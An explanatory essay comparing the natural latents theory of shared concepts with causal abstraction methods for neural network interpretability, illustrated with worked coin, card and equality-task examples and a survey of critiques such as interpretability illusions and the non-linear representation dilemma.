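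Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Their Dangly Bit Lemma says that if X fixes Y to within some error, then adding an arrow from X to a new copy of Y in any correct diagram increases the diagram's error by at most that amount. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* applies the lemma twice to the mediation diagram, X₁ ← M → X₂, adding one copy of R that depends on X₁ and another that depends on X₂. Removing X₁ and X₂ then leaves R ← M → R, so M mediates between R and itself and therefore fixes R.

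The diagrams are longer, but they apply directly to causal structures with many variables. The entropy version, according to *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, still works almost unchanged with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string) in place of entropy. This lets someone apply the result to a single dataset without assuming a probability distribution behind it.

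### The bound on 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell check how large the error is in their example of a coin with unknown bias. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips, M is the bias, and R is the first batch's majority face. The mediation error is exactly zero and the first batch determines R, so the only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R that remain after seeing only the second batch.

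They get this figure by working out the chance of each majority for every possible number of heads in the second batch. All 1,001 numbers are equally likely because all biases are. If the second batch has 500 heads, the first batch's majority is equally likely to be heads or tails, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it has 550, there is only about a 1% chance that the first batch had more tails, and the uncertainty is about 0.09 bits. At 600 heads there is almost none. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in either direction. The majority is therefore in serious doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the range. One bit of uncertainty 6% of the time averages 0.06 bits.

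By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about which face won the first batch. The bound counts the redundancy error twice, but one of the two errors is zero here, so keeping them separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the looser bound is only about three times the actual value.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

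A natural latent Λ over X₁ and X₂ satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions, so the theorem applies to it in two ways.

Since Λ is redundant, any variable that explains the whole connection between the observables must contain at least the information in Λ. This makes Λ the smallest mediator. In the gas, the positions and velocities of all the molecules between the two chunks would also mediate between them. An alien who tracked those molecules could calculate the temperature of the chunks from them, even if it had never heard of temperature.

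Because Λ also mediates between X₁ and X₂, it determines every redundant variable. It is therefore the largest redundant variable, containing all the information that someone could get from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature determines whether the gas is above 50°C, whether it is above 100°C, and the answer to every other question that someone could answer by looking at either chunk alone.

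Finally, if Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each is a function of the other. They can differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, someone who knows one has little uncertainty about the other. This is why it makes sense to talk about "the" natural latent of two observables. (The weaker, stochastic version of the definition lets a latent carry irrelevant extras such as the rainfall in Honolulu, but Lorell has since proved that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with an error at most a constant number of times larger.)

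Wentworth and Lorell think these properties also help explain why different minds end up with the same concepts. A system with limited memory that predicts some things from others will tend to keep the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction, which is the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs are missing or unreliable will tend to track the information it can get from any of them, and the largest redundant variable contains all of that information. This is a reasonable intuition rather than a theorem, and the pressures it describes act on both brains and trained networks.

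### When Alice can be sure

Half of the guarantee now follows. Bob's variable B mediates by assumption. If Alice's variable A is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so she can conclude that it is a function of B without knowing anything else about Bob.

The other half of the result is that if A mediates but isn't natural, there is no guarantee. Bob could take the first observable itself as his latent variable, so that B = X₁. This B is a mediator because once it is known, X₁ can no longer vary or be correlated with X₂. For the guarantee to hold here, A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also take B = X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too. A is then redundant, since redundancy means being a function of each observable. Because A also mediates, it is a natural latent.

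The argument also works when small errors are allowed. Alice may want someone who knows B to have at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, whichever mediator Bob uses as B. Setting B to X₁ and then to X₂ shows that both of her redundancy errors must then be at most ε.

The theorem has to assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of everything and translates perfectly into any model, but is useless. Mediation gives her concept content, and redundancy ensures that everyone else has that content too.

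Wentworth and Lorell want a result that holds for minds nobody has met yet, so Alice can't rule out a Bob who uses raw data as his explanation, however perverse that may seem. Ruling him out might guarantee that more of her concepts translate, but it would require her to assume something about how Bob thinks. A concept that isn't natural may still translate into a particular Bob's model, but Alice can't be sure of that in advance.

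The result partly answers the question about Bob's big, messy network and Alice's biased die. If some set of variables in his network explains the whole connection between two long runs of rolls, then anyone who knows the values of those variables can work out the die's bias to reasonable precision. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people trying to communicate can similarly look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. They still have to work out which word goes with which latent, which is hard.

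### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. In the exact case, a pair has one if and only if the two observables always agree on some feature and are independent given its value. That feature is then a natural latent. Redundancy requires the agreement, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint, and mediation requires the independence.

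Suppose a dealer with two packs of cards picks a suit at random and then deals one card of that suit from each pack. The two cards always have the same suit, and their ranks are independent given the suit. The suit is an exact natural latent, with 2 bits of information. But if the dealer dealt both cards from the same pack, the suit would no longer mediate exactly, because the second card could never have the same rank as the first.

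The exact conditions for a natural latent are older than the name. In the 1970s, Péter Gács and János Körner studied the largest variable that can be computed from each of two others separately, and its entropy became known as the common information of the two. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), this is never more than their mutual information, and equals it only when the two variables are independent given the shared variable, that is, when an exact natural latent exists. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gives both conditions for a shared variable Q: I(X; Y | Q) = 0, which is exact mediation, and H(Q | X) = H(Q | Y) = 0, which is exact redundancy.

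A serious weakness of the older idea is that two highly correlated variables can have nothing exactly in common. Suppose the dealer slips once in a hundred deals and takes the second card from one of the other three suits. The cards still share about 1.9 bits of information, but no feature of the two cards now matches every time, so their common information drops from 2 bits to zero. Wentworth and Lorell's error terms hardly change. The first card's suit still mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is only about 0.1 bits.

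Slips like this are normal outside card games. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if every combination of values is possible, however unlikely, then only independent observables have an exact natural latent, and that latent is a constant. Any two batches of coin flips are possible together, so even "which coin it is" cannot be an exact natural latent. Their main additions to the older work are bounds that still hold under small errors and the connection to translation between minds.

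### Gases, dice and the choice of observables

The gas comes close to the exact case. A chunk of gas that is tiny by everyday standards still has an enormous number of molecules, so each chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates nearly always agree, which is the approximate constraint. Chaotic collisions wipe out any other connection between chunks far enough apart, so they are nearly independent given the temperature. This fails for chunks that touch, because molecules near the boundary affect each other in ways the temperature doesn't capture.

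A die rolled 1,000 times is a harder case. The rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds. But if each roll is a separate observable, redundancy fails badly, since one roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, under which leaving out any one roll must make almost no difference to the estimate. The die meets this condition, because 999 rolls are nearly as informative as 1,000. But the bound then adds up an error for every observable, so with 1,000 rolls the total can be large even if each error is small.

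Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each half gives a decent estimate of the bias by itself, and the bound now contains only two redundancy errors. Grouping doesn't increase the mediation error, because any variable that makes all 1,000 rolls independent also makes the two halves independent.

The latent can capture the bias only "to reasonable precision", as a rounded value, because nobody can work out the exact bias from 500 rolls. Coarser rounding makes it easier for the two halves to agree but leaves out more of what connects them. For the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, which share about 3.9 bits of information, rounding the first batch's proportion of heads to the nearest tenth gives a redundancy error of about 0.5 bits and a mediation error of about 0.9 bits. More flips would increase the shared information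 and allow finer rounding, but they wouldn't remove the trade-off. A coin's bias is therefore a natural latent in a looser sense than "which of two very different coins it is", where both errors quickly become negligible as flips are added.

The exact frequency of each face over all 1,000 rolls is too precise to stand in for the bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, but not given the exact frequencies, because someone who knows those frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one by seeing which face is missing from the count. Wentworth and Lorell warn that details of this kind tend to cause the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents.

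### What the guarantee assumes

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about anything else. Even a small disagreement about X₁ and X₂ can invalidate the guarantee. The independence that mediation requires only has to hold in each agent's own model, so two people with the same mistaken beliefs can still translate their concepts.

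They must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind pieces of the world that are far apart in space or time, but the mathematics allows any division. The trick coin has a good natural latent over batches of ten flips but none over single flips, and the definition does not determine which division to use. The choice is obvious for gases and dice, but for a stream of camera images someone still has to specify the observables.

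The third assumption is that Bob's latent mediates. Some networks satisfy this without being designed to have a latent variable. Suppose a network reads the first batch of flips, keeps an internal summary of it, and gives the right probabilities for the second batch using only that summary. Given the summary, the first batch provides no further information about the second, so the summary is a mediator, and any natural latent over the two batches must be a function of it. But a network that only sorts photographs into categories never has to predict one part of its input from another, so it may not contain a mediator.

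Even when all three assumptions hold, the function that takes Bob's variable to Alice's may be very complicated. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's original account gives the example of a mind with so much computing power that it replaces the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The theorem still applies, and the mind still contains the information in "tree", but not in a form that is easy to extract. The reader thinks this matters little for communication, since such a mind could work out what people mean by "tree". It matters more for someone trying to find the concept by examining the mind's internals.

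## One example judged by both definitions

The equality task is small enough to check against both definitions by hand. This illustration doesn't come from either group's papers. Suppose each of the objects w, x, y and z is independently a pentagon or a triangle with equal probability, which gives 16 equally likely inputs. Let E be the variable "w equals x" (Y₁ in the high-level model) and F the variable "y equals z". The label is the correct answer, which is "true" when E and F agree and "false" otherwise.

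Causal abstraction tests whether a particular system has E. By this test, the networks that Geiger and colleagues trained have E, because DAS found directions in the first layer that behave like E under swaps, with an IIA of 0.99. The printed table of answers doesn't have E, because it has nothing to swap. Naturalness can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the objects and the labels, which are the same for the network, the table and a person.

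### Five ways to divide the data

Since E is about w and x, the obvious choice is to make w one observable and x the other. E then fails both conditions. Redundancy requires either shape alone to reveal whether the two match. But if w is a pentagon, x is still equally likely to be either shape, so

H(E | w) = 1 bit

and H(E | x) = 1 bit for the same reason. Mediation requires w and x to be independent for someone who knows E. They start out independent, and knowing E is what connects them. If the shapes match, w reveals x directly, and if they don't, x must be the other shape:

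I(w; x | E) = H(x | E) − H(x | w, E) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Neither error could be larger, because E and x each have only 1 bit of entropy. (With three equally likely shapes, both errors are 0.92 bits, which is again the whole entropy of E.) A constant, by contrast, is an exact natural latent, because w and x are independent and there is no dependence to mediate.

Now let one observable be the pair (w, x) and the other be (y, z, label). Redundancy then holds exactly, because E can be computed from either one. The pair (w, x) determines E directly. In the other observable, y and z determine F, and the label shows whether E equals F. For instance, if y is a pentagon, z is a triangle and the label is "true", then F is false, so E is false too.

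To check mediation, suppose E is true. The first pair is then either two pentagons or two triangles, the second pair can be any of four combinations, and the label equals F. All 2 × 4 = 8 possibilities are equally likely, so knowing the shapes in the first pair doesn't help predict the second pair or the label. The same count works when E is false. Both errors are zero, so E is an exact natural latent.

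The table adds three more divisions. Errors are in bits, and the redundancy column gives the largest error for any of the observables.

| Observables | Mediation error of E | Redundancy error of E | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w / x | 1 | 1 | a constant |
| (w, x) / (y, z) | 0 | 1 | a constant |
| (w, x) / (y, z, label) | 0 | 0 | E |
| (w, x, y, z) / label | 1 | 1 | the label |
| (w, x) / (y, z) / label | 1 | 1 | none |

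Someone studying a classifier would probably first separate the inputs from the label, and the only natural latent would then be the label. The three-way division has no natural latent. E, F and the label are pairwise independent, so no feature shows up in all three observables. But any two of E, F and the label determine the third, so the observables aren't independent either.

Similarly, F is natural over (y, z) and (w, x, label), but it fails both conditions by one bit over the division that makes E natural. No division can make both comparisons natural, because natural latents over the same observables determine one another, and E and F are independent. The high-level model with both comparisons, on which DAS scored 1.00, therefore requires two separate divisions.

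So whether E is natural depends on how the researcher divides the observables, much as a result from causal abstraction depends on the hypothesis being tested. When the hypothesis was that a network stores the identity of w, DAS scored close to chance on the same networks. E is natural under the division that keeps w and x together and puts the label with the other pair. A researcher who didn't already suspect that the network compares w with x might never try that division.

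Whether E is a natural latent also depends on the probabilities. If y always copied w, E would still be redundant, but it would no longer mediate, because someone who knew E could still use w to predict y. The natural latent would then be the whole pair (w, x). A network that already compares w with x would keep doing so, and each swap would have the same effect as before.

### What a mediating state leaves open

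In one situation, the division isn't a hint about the answer. Suppose a system sees w and x, keeps some internal state, loses sight of both shapes, and must then give the right label for any y and z. The division is now between what the system saw earlier and what it sees later. The state has to carry everything that connects the two pairs, so it is a mediator, and by the translation theorem E is a function of it. The theorem isn't needed here, because when the second pair is two pentagons, the system's answer is E.

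But the state might be E, or it might be a record of w and x side by side, which the system compares only at the end. The theorem covers both. The amount of information separates these two states, since E is 1 bit and the pair is 2 bits, but it doesn't work in every case. Consider a *recording network* whose state holds w and x, and a *comparing network* whose state holds w and E. With only two shapes, w and E determine x, and w and x determine E. The two states therefore contain the same 2 bits, and every entropy in Wentworth and Lorell's theory is the same for both. This is deliberate, since the theory treats variables as the same if they differ only by relabelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

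An intervention can distinguish the two networks. Suppose the base input is four pentagons and the source is two triangles followed by two pentagons. Both have the label "true", and E is true in both, so the high-level model predicts that swapping E will leave the answer at "true".

Copying the second item of the state from the source run into the base run changes nothing in the comparing network, because that item is "match" in both runs, and the answer stays "true". In the recording network, the same copy changes the state to pentagon, triangle. The later layers detect a mismatch, and the answer becomes "false". Copying only the first item also has no effect on the comparing network and gives "false" in the recording network, so neither item of the recording network's state can stand for E.

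Copying both items together gives the predicted answer in either network, so a swap can distinguish the networks only if it replaces just part of the state. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched for smaller parts within the directions DAS had found, and discovered that BERT's apparent relation between two words was a record of the words themselves.

The separation also depends on what counts as an item. If the network codes the two shapes as +1 and −1, E corresponds to the product of w and x. No weighted sum of w and x depends on E alone, so no rotation of the recording network's state gives E its own direction. But an alignment map that allowed multiplication could turn (w, x) into (w, wx), and a researcher could then change E separately in the recording network too. The distinction between a comparing network and a recording network therefore holds only if there is some limit on the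 recodings a researcher may use.

The networks that Geiger and colleagues trained also differ from this example in receiving all four objects at once, so their layers need not be mediators. A layer that holds only the final answer doesn't mediate between (w, x) and (y, z, label), because if the label is "true" and the first pair matches, the second pair must match too. The theorem gives no guarantee about E in such a layer, which fits the near-chance scores DAS had in the third layer. A layer that holds both comparisons does mediate. Anyone applying the theorem to such a network would first have to check whether each layer mediates.

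| | Causal abstraction | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | A system whose parts someone can overwrite, a high-level model, and a permitted kind of alignment map | A probability distribution over some observables, and a division of them |
| Ranges over | Interventions on that one system | All latent variables that mediate between the observables, in any model with the same predictions |
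| Guarantees | Setting the matching part has the effect that the high-level model predicts | Knowing any mediator's value is enough to work out the concept's value, to within the stated error |
| What would refute a claim | A swap whose result differs from the prediction | Observables that remain dependent given the latent, or an observable that leaves the latent uncertain |

The last row is about exact claims. A single bad swap or a small leftover dependence doesn't refute an approximate claim, so someone has to decide how much error is too much. The translation theorem is proved, so no experiment could refute it. If a network's state seemed to mediate but didn't determine E, either the measurements or one of the assumptions would have to be wrong, such as the assumption that the network makes the right predictions.

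### Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern

Wentworth reviewed Beckers and Halpern's paper on causal abstraction in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* (2020), before the natural latents theory existed, and disputed one of its conjectures. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured, without proof, that any strong τ-abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. If so, requiring a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable would add almost nothing.

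Wentworth thought this was probably wrong, because a model can stop being a constructive abstraction when the low-level description changes. His example was a fluid model that summarizes many particles bouncing off each other like billiard balls. The low-level description can list the position and momentum of each particle, or the mass and momentum at each location in space. He treats these two descriptions as equivalent. Each patch of fluid corresponds to a fixed set of entries in the list of locations. But no fixed grouping works for the list of particles, because which particles belong to a patch depends on where they are. The fluid model would therefore be a constructive abstraction of the list of locations but not of the list of particles.

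A reader who was working with Frederick Eberhardt asked Wentworth to write up the counterexample. The reader had also expected the conjecture to fail easily, but each attempt had produced either a model with causal loops or something that wasn't a strong abstraction. Wentworth then withdrew the fluid example because it isn't a τ-abstraction. He added that τ-abstraction now seemed to apply much more narrowly than he had thought.

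He doesn't explain in his comment what went wrong, but one obstacle is clear. Setting the density of one patch while leaving the rest of the fluid free would mean fixing the positions of some particles but not others. Any free particle could move into the patch and change its density, and fixing every particle would determine the whole fluid. Setting the patch's density therefore has no low-level counterpart, and a strong τ-abstraction needs one.

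He replaced it with a model whose variables are scrambled. It is like putting three letters into three numbered boxes in a shuffled order and keeping a note of which letter went into which box. The low-level model lists the contents by box, and the high-level model lists them by letter. Finding any letter requires the note, so every high-level variable depends on the note, which is a single low-level variable. Constructive abstraction doesn't allow this, because the note can belong to only one group. Wentworth was fairly sure the example met all the conditions for a strong τ-abstraction. He hadn't ruled out that another alignment map would make it constructive, but he doubted one existed.

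The worry behind both examples was sound, and the 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues largely resolves it by allowing a reversible recoding of the low-level model before any grouping. In the scrambled model, the recoding would use the note to relist the contents by letter. This is reversible as long as the note is kept. Afterwards, each letter has its own variable, and the note is one of the variables the summary leaves out. The drawback, as with the recording network, is that more permissive recodings make it easier to find a variable in a system that never computes it separately.

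The reader who asked for the counterexample also recommended the approximate version of the theory by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, especially its use of a probability distribution over interventions. Temperature then doesn't have to behave sensibly when someone freezes half a room and burns the other half so that the average energy stays the same, because such an intervention would get very little weight.

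### Work that could join the two lines

Erik Jenner wrote his *Research agenda* (2023) about two months into a project to find a more general theory of abstraction, before he had any theorems or experiments. He describes a computation as a set of memory states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. An abstraction throws away some of the information in each state. It is consistent if running a step and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then running a simplified step. Causal abstraction also requires two routes to give the same result, but with interventions in place of program steps.

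Consistency alone permits two useless abstractions of a computation, the full computation itself and a summary with a single state that never changes. Jenner therefore also wants an abstraction to be as small as possible while still predicting the parts of the output that someone cares about. The two conditions on natural latents exclude much the same extremes.

The two approaches agree on the equality task. Suppose a program reads w, x, y and z in turn. After two shapes, the least it must store to answer correctly for every continuation is E, because a pair of pentagons and a pair of triangles lead to the same answers from then on. E is also the natural latent over (w, x) and (y, z, label). But E is an equally good abstraction of a program that stores both shapes and compares them at the end, so this framework doesn't separate the recording network from the comparing one either.

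Jenner considered his mathematics much closer to causal abstraction than to Wentworth's. Wentworth's account relies on noise that wipes out details over a distance, and a fully known deterministic program has no such noise. Jenner suggested a possible link between the two: the right abstraction of a network may depend on its inputs. If a network contains a circuit that detects trees, "tree detector" is less clearly the right description when the only inputs are random pixels. He thought it speculative, though not impossible, that the two approaches would eventually converge.

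*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) starts from a limitation of causal graphs, which use arrows to show which variables depend on which. An example is a list of numbers, their average, and a third quantity that equals the average plus some noise. Once we know the average, the list gives no further information about the third quantity. The third quantity also gives no further information about the average once we know the list, because the list fixes the average. No causal graph shows exactly this pattern of independence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest this is one way to see why causal abstraction keeps the detailed model and its summary separate and connects them with a map.

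They instead build everything from independent sources of randomness, which they call factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the equality task, the factors are the four shapes. The history of w is w, the history of E is w and x, and the history of the label is all four. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so E comes before the label. The same model can contain both detailed variables and summaries.

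Their main theorem says that two variables are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors exactly when their histories don't overlap, and a similar rule holds when a third variable is known. This shows which results for E depend on the particular probabilities in the example. Given E, the history of (w, x) is w and x, and the history of (y, z, label) is y and z. These histories don't overlap, so E mediates however common pentagons are, provided the shapes remain independent. But w is independent of E only because both shapes are equally likely. If x is a pentagon 51% of the time, seeing a pentagon as w makes a match slightly more likely. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but don't develop it. Their theorem is also about exact independence, while most useful natural latents are approximate.

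Two other papers connect different formulations of causal abstraction. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) links constructive abstraction to causal graphs whose nodes stand for clusters of variables, which lets researchers carry results from one to the other. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes fit together, to define an abstraction as a natural transformation, a standard way to translate consistently between two interpretations of the same structure. Exact transformations, constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and the rotated version behind DAS are all special cases of this definition.

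Lorenz and Tull show exactly how much weaker a test by interchange interventions is than constructive abstraction, which requires agreement for any values forced on the low-level variables. Interchange abstraction requires agreement only for values that the network reaches on some input, so it doesn't cover forcing the "and" network's first activation to 1.34, which no input produces. They also define a stronger notion, which requires both agreement under interventions and a match between each rule of the high-level model and a piece of the low-level one. The notions they unify are all causal, but their framework uses probabilities and conditional structure, so it may be reasonable to state mediation and redundancy in it as well.

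Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, come closer to the question Wentworth and Lorell ask. They test whether two networks solve a task in the same way, without having to specify what that way is. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no causal role in the task. Then they check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the networks work alike, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

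Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01.

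They then tested a sentence-completion task on which earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 language models use one circuit and the Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families were more alike than expected. With such a result, a researcher could study a small Pythia model in place of one more than ten times its size.

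Sun and Toneva answer this question about convergence with definitions taken from causal abstraction. Their measure of similarity is how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. It should detect a difference between the recording and comparing networks that entropies miss, because no linear map turns w and x into E. But using it requires access to both networks' activations and knowing which components the task doesn't use. Alice could use it to compare herself with a Bob whose activations she can examine, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also applies to a Bob she has never met.

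## Does a high swapping score show that the network uses the concept?

DAS searches a huge number of rotations for the one with the highest IIA, so it may find structure the network doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on untrained networks. These networks got the equality task right half the time, no better than guessing, so a reliable search should have found nothing.

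In small untrained networks, DAS found nothing. The four objects together took up 16 numbers, and DAS raised the IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than that. Geiger and colleagues had predicted this, because a wider layer contains more random structure, and some of it will happen to change the output in the right way. They take the result as a sign that DAS can't build new abilities out of randomness. The result is more reassuring about the trained equality networks, whose layers had only 16 or 32 neurons, than about BERT, where the rotation covered 768 dimensions. A score from a wide layer should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained version of the same network.

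### A pathway that is normally silent

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that swapping can mislead even in a trained network that computes the concept, because swapping along a direction in a layer may change the output through a pathway that is inactive on every natural input.

An invented network with three activations shows how. Let c be the value of the concept, either +1 or −1.

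- h₁ = c, but later layers ignore it.
- h₂ = 0 on every input, although later layers would respond if it changed.
- h₃ = c, and the network gets its answer from it.

The output is h₃ + 2h₂, and a positive output means "true". The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/√2. If the base has c = −1 and the source has c = +1, swapping this coordinate changes the base's activations from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), so the output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, as the high-level model predicts. The reverse swap works too, and swaps between inputs with the same c change nothing, so the IIA is 100%.

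Yet this direction combines an activation that later layers don't use with one that is always zero. Swapping h₃, the activation the network relies on, also scores 100% and produces the same outputs, so the DAS loss does not favor h₃ over this direction.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. They argued that an explanation found by DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the network, according to Méloux, Portet and colleagues in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Sutter, Minder and colleagues add in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the reply also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the invented network, for instance, setting the mixed direction does change the output, so in one sense it is a cause.

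Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, so the disagreement is probably more about what an explanation is for than about the facts. The reply seems right for someone who wants to control the network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answers, because the invented network never uses the mixed direction.

### When the alignment map does the computing

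Sutter and colleagues make a broader objection. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible recoding of a layer, and they prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map gives perfect agreement on every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

- The inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
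- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind language models, almost surely satisfy the second if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory when there are very many possible outputs, but they cite evidence that it rarely fails in practice.

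The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from them anything that depends on the input, including whether w equals x, even if the network never compares the two. The map puts the result in one coordinate and keeps a record of the input in the others. After a swap, the inverse map sends the new combination of coordinates to activations from which the rest of the network produces the same answer as the algorithm. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The outputs therefore match because the map carries out the algorithm.

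A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find one, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In place of a rotation they used a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. On trained equality networks, rotations reproduced the earlier drop in scores between the first layer and the third. The non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. On untrained networks they exceeded 80%, though such networks can only guess at the task. (The identity of w stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was there but the map was too small to extract it.)

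The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level variable was the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, and the problem in practice is worse than the proof implies.

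Testing the learned map on new kinds of input gives some protection against a misleading score. The map did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. But the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the maps in the main experiments did work on unseen inputs of a familiar kind.

The more common protection is to allow only rotations. A rotation can't compute whether w equals x from separate records of the two shapes, so if it isolates the comparison, the network has probably done the comparing. Allowing only rotations also assumes that a network stores each concept along its own set of straight directions. Searching only whole neurons requires the stronger assumption that each concept has its own neurons. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some information is stored along curves, and that language models place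 the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation could still isolate the plane that contains a circle, though.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. With unrestricted maps, a high score isn't evidence that the network uses the concept, and with rotations, the result depends on an assumption that researchers can't check with the same test. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, since a complicated probe can learn a concept that the network never computes. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. As the largest Pythia model trained, the score from rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy, while the most complicated maps scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours rotations but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations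 also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

The dilemma seems to weaken the evidence from low scores more than the evidence from high ones. A low score from a rotation may mean that the network lacks the concept or stores it along a curve. A high score from a rotation in a narrow layer is still decent evidence that the network uses the concept, because a map that simple can't compute much on its own.

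### Several explanations for one network

Even with a simple alignment map, a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't rule out another. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could calculate this in many ways. It could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

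Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their intermediate steps to neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of these perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect matches, though adding functions beyond the fourth made no clear difference.

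These counts may exaggerate the problem. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count two locations for the same algorithm as incompatible explanations, although a network could store the same value twice. They found 3,209 rival explanations in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits, but these were circuits (parts of the network that reproduce its answers on their own), not matches found by swapping. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores in the same network, so researchers have to test the rivals too.

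They discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept more than one explanation, just as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest moving closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, in which the high-level model has to account for all of the network's states. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough.

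### Which swaps to make and what to compare

A high score is ambiguous partly because IIA compares only outputs. If a high-level model contains a step that never affects its output, no swap can show that the network lacks that step. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't prove that a high-level model with several intermediate variables is an abstraction in the full sense.

Swapping one variable at a time can also miss errors in a hypothesis. Suppose a network runs five copies of a calculation and takes a majority vote. Changing one copy never changes the result, so a hypothesis could misdescribe what each copy does and still pass. Swapping several variables at once, each from its own source, catches such errors.

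Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only swaps that should leave every value in the high-level model unchanged, then checks whether the network still performs as well. To test "w equals x", it could replace the relevant activations for two pentagons with those for two triangles, since the shapes in each pair match. An IIA test would also copy in activations from a mismatched pair and check that the answer changes as predicted.

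Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary swapping when an activation affects the output along several paths. It gives each path its own copy of the activation and can take each copy from a different input. This mixes more inputs and so exposes more errors, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing is more lenient in other respects. It always accepts the hypothesis that a network carries its whole input through to the end, because no permitted swap changes anything. It also compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas IIA checks each output separately. Each method therefore accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. Most of these choices are independent, so a researcher could combine the separate paths of causal scrubbing with the output-by-output comparison of IIA.

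### Abstractions that hold only on some inputs

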